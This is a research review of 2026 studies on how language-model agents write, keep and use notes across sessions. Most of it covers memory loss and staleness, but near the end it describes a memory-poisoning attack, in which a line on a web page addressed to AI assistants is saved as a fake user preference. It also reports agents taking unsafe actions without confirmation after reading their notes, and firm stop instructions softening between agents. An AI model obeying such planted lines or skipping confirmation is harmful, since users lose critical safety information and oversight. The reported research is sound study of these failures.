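Suppose an agent can spend the rest of its session on a small job worth 4, or start a larger one worth 10 that a later session would have to finish from its notes. Let u be the chance that the later session reads the notes and finishes the job, and w the weight the agent gives to results after its own session ends. Starting the larger job is better if 10wu is more than 4. If the agent gives later results the same weight as present ones (w = 1), u must be above 0.4. If it gives them half the weight, u must be above 0.8. If w is 0.4 or less, starting the larger job is not better even if the later session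 is certain to finish it.

In practice, an agent may write notes without making this calculation. Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to read the notes and add to them in every session. In effect, the developer has chosen the policy in advance, as the driver does in the bar, and the agent only has to follow it. This also avoids the situation in which no session writes notes because no session reads them.

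An agent that writes notes doesn't necessarily value the future. The agents in Cloos and colleagues' study had no assigned task, yet they recorded routes, techniques and experiments for thirty hours, and their files grew at a roughly steady rate. But they started with files for this purpose, and most also had a description of themselves as curious and interested in learning, so the habit may have come from the set-up alone.

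Herd expects memory to matter most for long jobs. He compares an agent without it to a person who can no longer form new memories, who could do simple office work from written instructions but couldn't learn from mistakes or keep track of a large project with many interdependent parts. The example of the two jobs gives his view some support, because better notes raise u and so can give an agent reason to start work that takes many sessions even if w, the weight it gives to the future, stays the same.

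In 2025 Herd doubted that agents were competent enough to direct their own memory, and knew of none that did so in the way he had in mind. Claude Code now decides what to note, and does so by default when it runs on a user's own machine. A commenter on Herd's post made a more basic objection, that a model can't really learn anything new because its weights don't change after release, and that text in the context window is too weak a substitute. The island experiment counts against the strong form of this claim. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes on a particular technique, the agent did worse on the task that needed it, so the notes had contained a skill as well as a record.

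Notes may also matter less if sessions get longer. The Anthropic engineer's agents could build a whole application in one continuous session, using automatic summaries instead of handoff files. But a summary is also a note from the agent to its later self, and like a log, it can leave out something the agent will need.

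## Experiments on notes and memory in language model agents

The billing agent is an invented example, but in 2026 several research groups measured what real models lose when they have to work from notes. Their results bear on four parts of the theory: how likely a note is to survive, how likely it is to be out of date, how much it can hold, and what a later session does after reading it.

### A word that nobody wrote down

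To host a game of Hangman, you have to think of a word and remember it while someone else guesses the letters. A chatbot often can't do this, because the reasoning in which it chose the word disappears before its next reply, leaving only the conversation so far.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a host that sees only the conversation cannot both keep the word secret and answer consistently. Suppose the board reads "_able" and the player guesses C. The host should say yes if its word is "cable" and no if its word is "table". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host is equally likely to say yes in either.

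The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. A host that always chose "cable" would need no memory, like the woman who always parks upstairs and doesn't need to remember where her car is, but regular opponents would soon notice. In hangman, the host has to make one random choice at the start and still know it later, and new coin tosses can't replace that choice.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models, with 50 games for each model and method. After four turns they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates that fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Given only the conversation, the models passed 2 to 12 percent of the time. Four existing memory systems did no better than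 14 percent, because they store what has been said in the conversation, and the word had not been said.

When the program made the models rewrite a private note every turn, the four models passed 76, 98, 92 and 100 percent of the time. The note was usually shorter than 100 tokens (word fragments). Keeping all the model's past reasoning worked about as well but took roughly ten times as much text. When the models decided whether to update the note, they passed only 50, 72, 12 and 78 percent of the time, so some of them could use a note but didn't reliably write one. The note didn't always help. In a second game, where the model plays a patient with a secret illness, one model passed 18 percent of the time with the note and 12 percent without it.

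### Reading a note and acting on it

A note can help only if its contents affect what the reader does. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) checked this for three small open models that played five games with hidden information, including Harold Kuhn's three-card poker game. They compared every decision with the play of an algorithm that comes very close to equilibrium. At each decision, they also asked the model, in a separate request, how likely each possible hidden card or move was.

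The models played with no memory of earlier hands, with a running summary, or with a summary and a transcript of recent hands. They always saw the current hand, so the experiment tests how they use a record of earlier hands, not whether they lose track of where they are in a hand.

Without memory, the model never varied its action with the situation in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play depends on the situation. Such a model treats different information sets as one, and no note can help it. Memory made play less rigid in 9 of the 13 pairings of model and game where it could have done so. But the models always gave their most likely reply in these runs, and when the researchers allowed a little randomness, the number fell from 9 to 4. The researchers also didn't test a longer prompt with no history in it, which might have made play less rigid by just as much.

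The models' play didn't clearly improve. With the fullest memory, one model did worse than a random player in 4 of the 20 pairings of game and opponent, up from 1. Another went from 6 to 9, and the third from 11 to 9. The models' stated beliefs moved further from the correct ones, but this is partly because of the scoring. Kingston and colleagues defined the correct belief as the one that fits an opponent playing the equilibrium, so a model that had learned how a different opponent actually played would lose points.

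### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what notes are worth. It uses 56 small text games with hidden rules, which Liu built. A model that knows the rules nearly always does well, and the rules fit into 300 characters. Each attempt starts from a different layout, so only the rules are worth passing on.

Liu compared one agent that makes eight attempts and remembers all of them with a chain of eight agents, each of which makes one attempt and leaves a 300-character note for the next. On a scale from 0 to 5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 with no information. In the second half of the eight attempts, it averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 with its whole history. Across six models, the agent with its whole history scored between 1.7 and 2.3 times as much as one with no information. This ratio is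 the nearest thing to a measured value of recall for language models, though it compares how the models played, not their best policies. The chains lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history.

Liu changed one thing at a time to find out where the loss occurs. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten games where it lost most.

| What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can see | Average score |
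|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every earlier attempt | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier attempt | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | No note | 4.24 |

An agent that reads the full record does as well as one that experienced the events. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowers the score by about 0.8, and summarising repeatedly, with each note written from the previous one, lowers it by another 1.8.

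Liu's explanation is that when a rule takes several attempts to work out, agents at first have only scattered observations. An agent that can't interpret them leaves them out of its note, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The best small memories for the urn of red and blue balls avoid this problem by keeping a state for evidence that doesn't yet settle the question. Asking the models for something similar, a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, didn't help (1.57 against 1.65). A note of 1,500 characters did help (3.83), presumably because it had room for observations as well as conclusions.

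When a fact was right in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it was right in the next one 89 percent of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time, and the next writer corrected a wrong one 16 percent of the time. By this measure, notes are much more useful for preserving conclusions than for reaching them.

A writer can also leave out something it knows. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a pilot in which an agent moved database tables one at a time, stopped partway, and had to resume from a record. To resume, it needed four facts, such as the next table in the plan and a setting it had discovered. With its full history, it succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 runs. With a note of its own, it succeeded in all 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 with 50 tables, and 1 with 200 tables. When the instructions listed the four facts to record, it succeeded every time, and with 200 tables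 it read 639 tokens instead of 8,308.

The checklist works partly because it tells the writer in advance what the reader will need. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* quantifies this. If a later session will need one of eight independent yes-or-no facts, the writer must leave eight bits unless it knows which fact will be needed, in which case one bit is enough. Developers can write such a checklist for a routine job, but for open-ended work they may not know what to include.

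Notes seem to matter less when an agent can see from the work itself how much has been done. In *Handoff Debt*, a 2026 study of coding agents that take over an unfinished task, the successor can always read the code. Liu reports that notes in that study reduced the successor's work but had a smaller effect on how often it solved the problem.

### Notes against the record they replace

None of these comparisons shows whether writing notes is worthwhile when the agent could search the original record instead. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested 11 memory systems with three models on three sets of questions about long histories. The systems turn conversations into summaries, lists of facts or networks of linked notes. As a baseline, the researchers let the model search the raw history twice for passages related to the question.

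The memory systems beat this simple search in only 9 of 99 comparisons, though all 99 results were better than answering with no history. On one set of questions about long chats, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6 percent correctly with no history, between 63 and 84 percent with the memory systems, and 90 percent with the search. The notes therefore helped a lot, but usually less than searching the record they were made from.

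This is expected in theory, since a summary can't hold more than its source. But the models didn't make the best use of the source. With the entire history in its context window, GPT-5.6 Luna got 84 percent, six points below its score with the search. He and colleagues found that some facts disappeared when the systems wrote their notes, and others became harder to find because the systems had split them up or reworded them. The systems also answered some questions that the search missed. For one system, using a different model, searching the original record alongside the notes raised the score from 73.6 to 82.8 percent.

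*The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, whose lead researchers work at a company that builds memory systems, reports a similar result. A model wrote a ledger of at most 4,096 bytes for each history without knowing the questions. On a similar set of long chats, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.10 with no history, 0.45 with the ledger, 0.42 with passages found by search, 0.64 with both and 0.66 with the full history. The ledger and the search evidently captured different information.

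*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* also counts the tokens used to write the notes. One set had 1,986 questions about only ten histories, so each ledger was used for many questions. Including the writing, the model read about 2,300 tokens per question, compared with 32,000 with the full history, and scored slightly higher. In another set, each history had a single question, and writing the ledger and answering from it took 115,743 tokens, slightly more than the 113,708 needed to read the whole history once. A note that only one session will use saves no reading unless the agent can write it as it goes along.

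### After fifty sessions

A driver's cross can rub off, or a cross from the night before can still be there. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured both faults and a third in ten memory systems over 50 sessions of simulated work. They planted facts in the conversations, changed some of them later, and tested the agent at ten points. The table gives results for five of the systems when GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions.

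| Kind of memory | Facts gone by session 50 | Changed facts answered with an old value | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the raw conversations | 0% | 54% | 37 points |
| MemoryOS, a system with several layers of storage | 0% | 85% | 22 points |
| A summary the model keeps rewriting | 56% | 13% | 21 points |
| A memory the model repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 4% | 17 points |
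| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 6% | 3 points |

The systems that keep everything don't lose facts, but they often retrieve an outdated version of a fact that has changed. The two that keep rewriting their memory stay more current but lose many facts that never changed. In the third fault, which has no counterpart on the driver's dashboard, the fact is still in storage but similar entries have crowded it out, and the model usually gives a confident wrong answer.

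In the driver's problem, always obeying the chalk cross is worse than having no chalk if the cross is stale more than two thirds of the time. MemoryOS exceeds that rate for facts that have changed, but not for facts in general.

How many facts survive in self-managed notes depends heavily on the model that writes them. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, lost 76 percent of the facts, GPT-6 Luna lost 9 percent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1 percent. When Zhu and colleagues switched to a new model halfway through, at session 30, some memories that the model rewrites lost far more facts than in an identical run without the switch, up to 64 percentage points more. Systems that store and search passages were almost unaffected.

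A note's wording can also hide that a fact is temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) reports that all 11 models tested tended to drop the verb form that marks something as temporary. They might store "is working from Leeds" as "works from Leeds". When notes kept the original form, models reading them judged the fact less likely to still hold, and two of them more often checked with the user before acting.

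Orders can weaken in the same way. The officer's "open fire" works because it can't turn into "consider opening fire" on the way, but an instruction passed between agents can soften. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies a firm instruction to stop that one agent passes to the next. A model that audited the handoffs found that the instruction lost force in about 28 percent of those that put a deadline before it or left the missing approval for someone later to sort out. It found no loss when the instruction was passed on directly.

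Even when the right fact reaches a later session, the agent may not use it. Zhu and colleagues repeated their questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", and accuracy was lower than on the original questions from the earliest sessions. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail. In *TriggerBench* (2026), leading models recalled a stored fact about 98 percent of the time when asked for it, in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, but were clearly worse at bringing it up unprompted when it mattered. The theory doesn't account for this failure because it assumes that an agent that can read its note knows what the note says when making a decision.

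### Following a wrong note

Language model agents often follow bad notes, although in theory a single agent can ignore them. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents short notes that were either helpful or plausible but wrong. In one set of tasks, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step between 63 and 72 percent of the time. When they did, they completed 17 to 31 percent of the tasks, compared with the 23 to 49 percent they would have completed without a note. Completion rates fell most for the models that did best without notes.

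The table gives results for a second set of 231 longer tasks, with the note in view at every step.

| Model | Success with no note | Change with a helpful note | Change with a wrong note | Share of wrong notes at which reading stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 points | −9.5 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 points | −10.8 points | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 points | −21.2 points | 59% |
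| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 points | −26.0 points | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that every note is either helpful or wrong in this way. These agents could benefit from reading notes even when many were wrong, because the helpful ones often contained something they couldn't find out for themselves. Helpful notes made much less difference in the first set of tasks, where Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.3 points from them and lost 20.8 from wrong ones. Reading notes there would improve its score only if fewer than about 6 percent were wrong. How far an agent should trust its notes therefore depends on how well it could do without them, as well as on how often they are wrong.

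The researchers deliberately wrote the misleading notes, or had a model write them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents mislead themselves. Chen and colleagues also used 684 tasks to test notes generated automatically from the agents' earlier attempts. With these notes, one model's success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points and another's fell by 1.9.

Warning the agent to check the note before acting reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the gain from helpful notes by 11 points. The agent did better when it first tried each task without notes and read the helpful note only after failing. In the first set of tasks, its success rate was 50.6 percent with this method, compared with 41.6 percent when it always read the note. The method needs a reliable sign of failure and a task that the agent can attempt twice, so it wouldn't suit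 tasks with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an invoice.

Notes that are accurate, or at least look harmless, can also mislead if they contain instructions, because a later session will often apply a general instruction to a situation its writer didn't have in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models to summarise a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved the line as a request from the user for very short answers and no warnings. In later conversations about everyday decisions, 93 and 84 percent of their answers left out something critical, such as the danger of running a generator near a garage. Without the planted line, the figures were 21 and 7 percent. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were not affected.

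When a brevity preference actually came from the user, all five models still left out critical points more often. Four of the five recovered more of the missing content when they listed what the user had to know before reading the user's profile. In effect, the agent works out what to do from the facts before it reads its stored instructions.

Models can also generalise too far from their own experience. *The Memory Trap* (2026) covers five Claude models that wrote notes after harmless interactions and then faced 200 scenarios about asking for confirmation. All five took more unsafe actions with the notes than without memory. The rate with notes ranged from about 5 percent for Claude Fable 5 to about 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes that seemed narrowly worded did nearly as much harm as broad ones.

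### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests the absent-minded driver's puzzle of whether a model that forgets will reject its own best plan when it comes to act, and whether a note prevents this. No such experiment has been found. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes closest, with a set of multiple-choice questions that includes whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself that has already chosen, unobserved. The answers show what a model says about such problems rather than how it acts when it faces one.

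The experiment would be easier to run on models than on the people Levati and colleagues studied. A researcher can clear a model's context completely, ask about the plan and the act in either order, and repeat each question a thousand times.

An experiment with unreliable notes separates the theories better than one with no notes. Without notes, a theory on which the driver can change only his present act makes him indifferent, so almost anything he does is consistent with it. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 0, 4 and 1, and a model's note that it has passed an intersection reaches the next session 40 percent of the time. Its best plan is always to continue when it finds no note. The formulas for the driver with chalk give these predictions for what a model with that plan will prefer when it finds no note.

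| How the model reasons | Chance of continuing when it finds no note |
|---|---|
| As a causal thirder or an evidential halfer | 1 |
| As an evidential thirder | 0.73 |
| By Piccione and Rubinstein's test, revising this act and later ones | 0.61 |

If the note survived more than five times in nine, the gap in the last row should disappear. The researcher would need to change the payoffs and the story, since models have been trained on the literature on the absent-minded driver. The model would also need to be able to give a probability or use a random number, because models may not randomise accurately on their own.

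These studies also didn't measure whether an agent will give up something in its present session to write a note for a later one. Most of them scored answers to questions, where a mistake doesn't affect the next session. Liu's games come closest to a series of linked decisions, but they are small and synthetic, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of the same size occur in software engineering or other real work.
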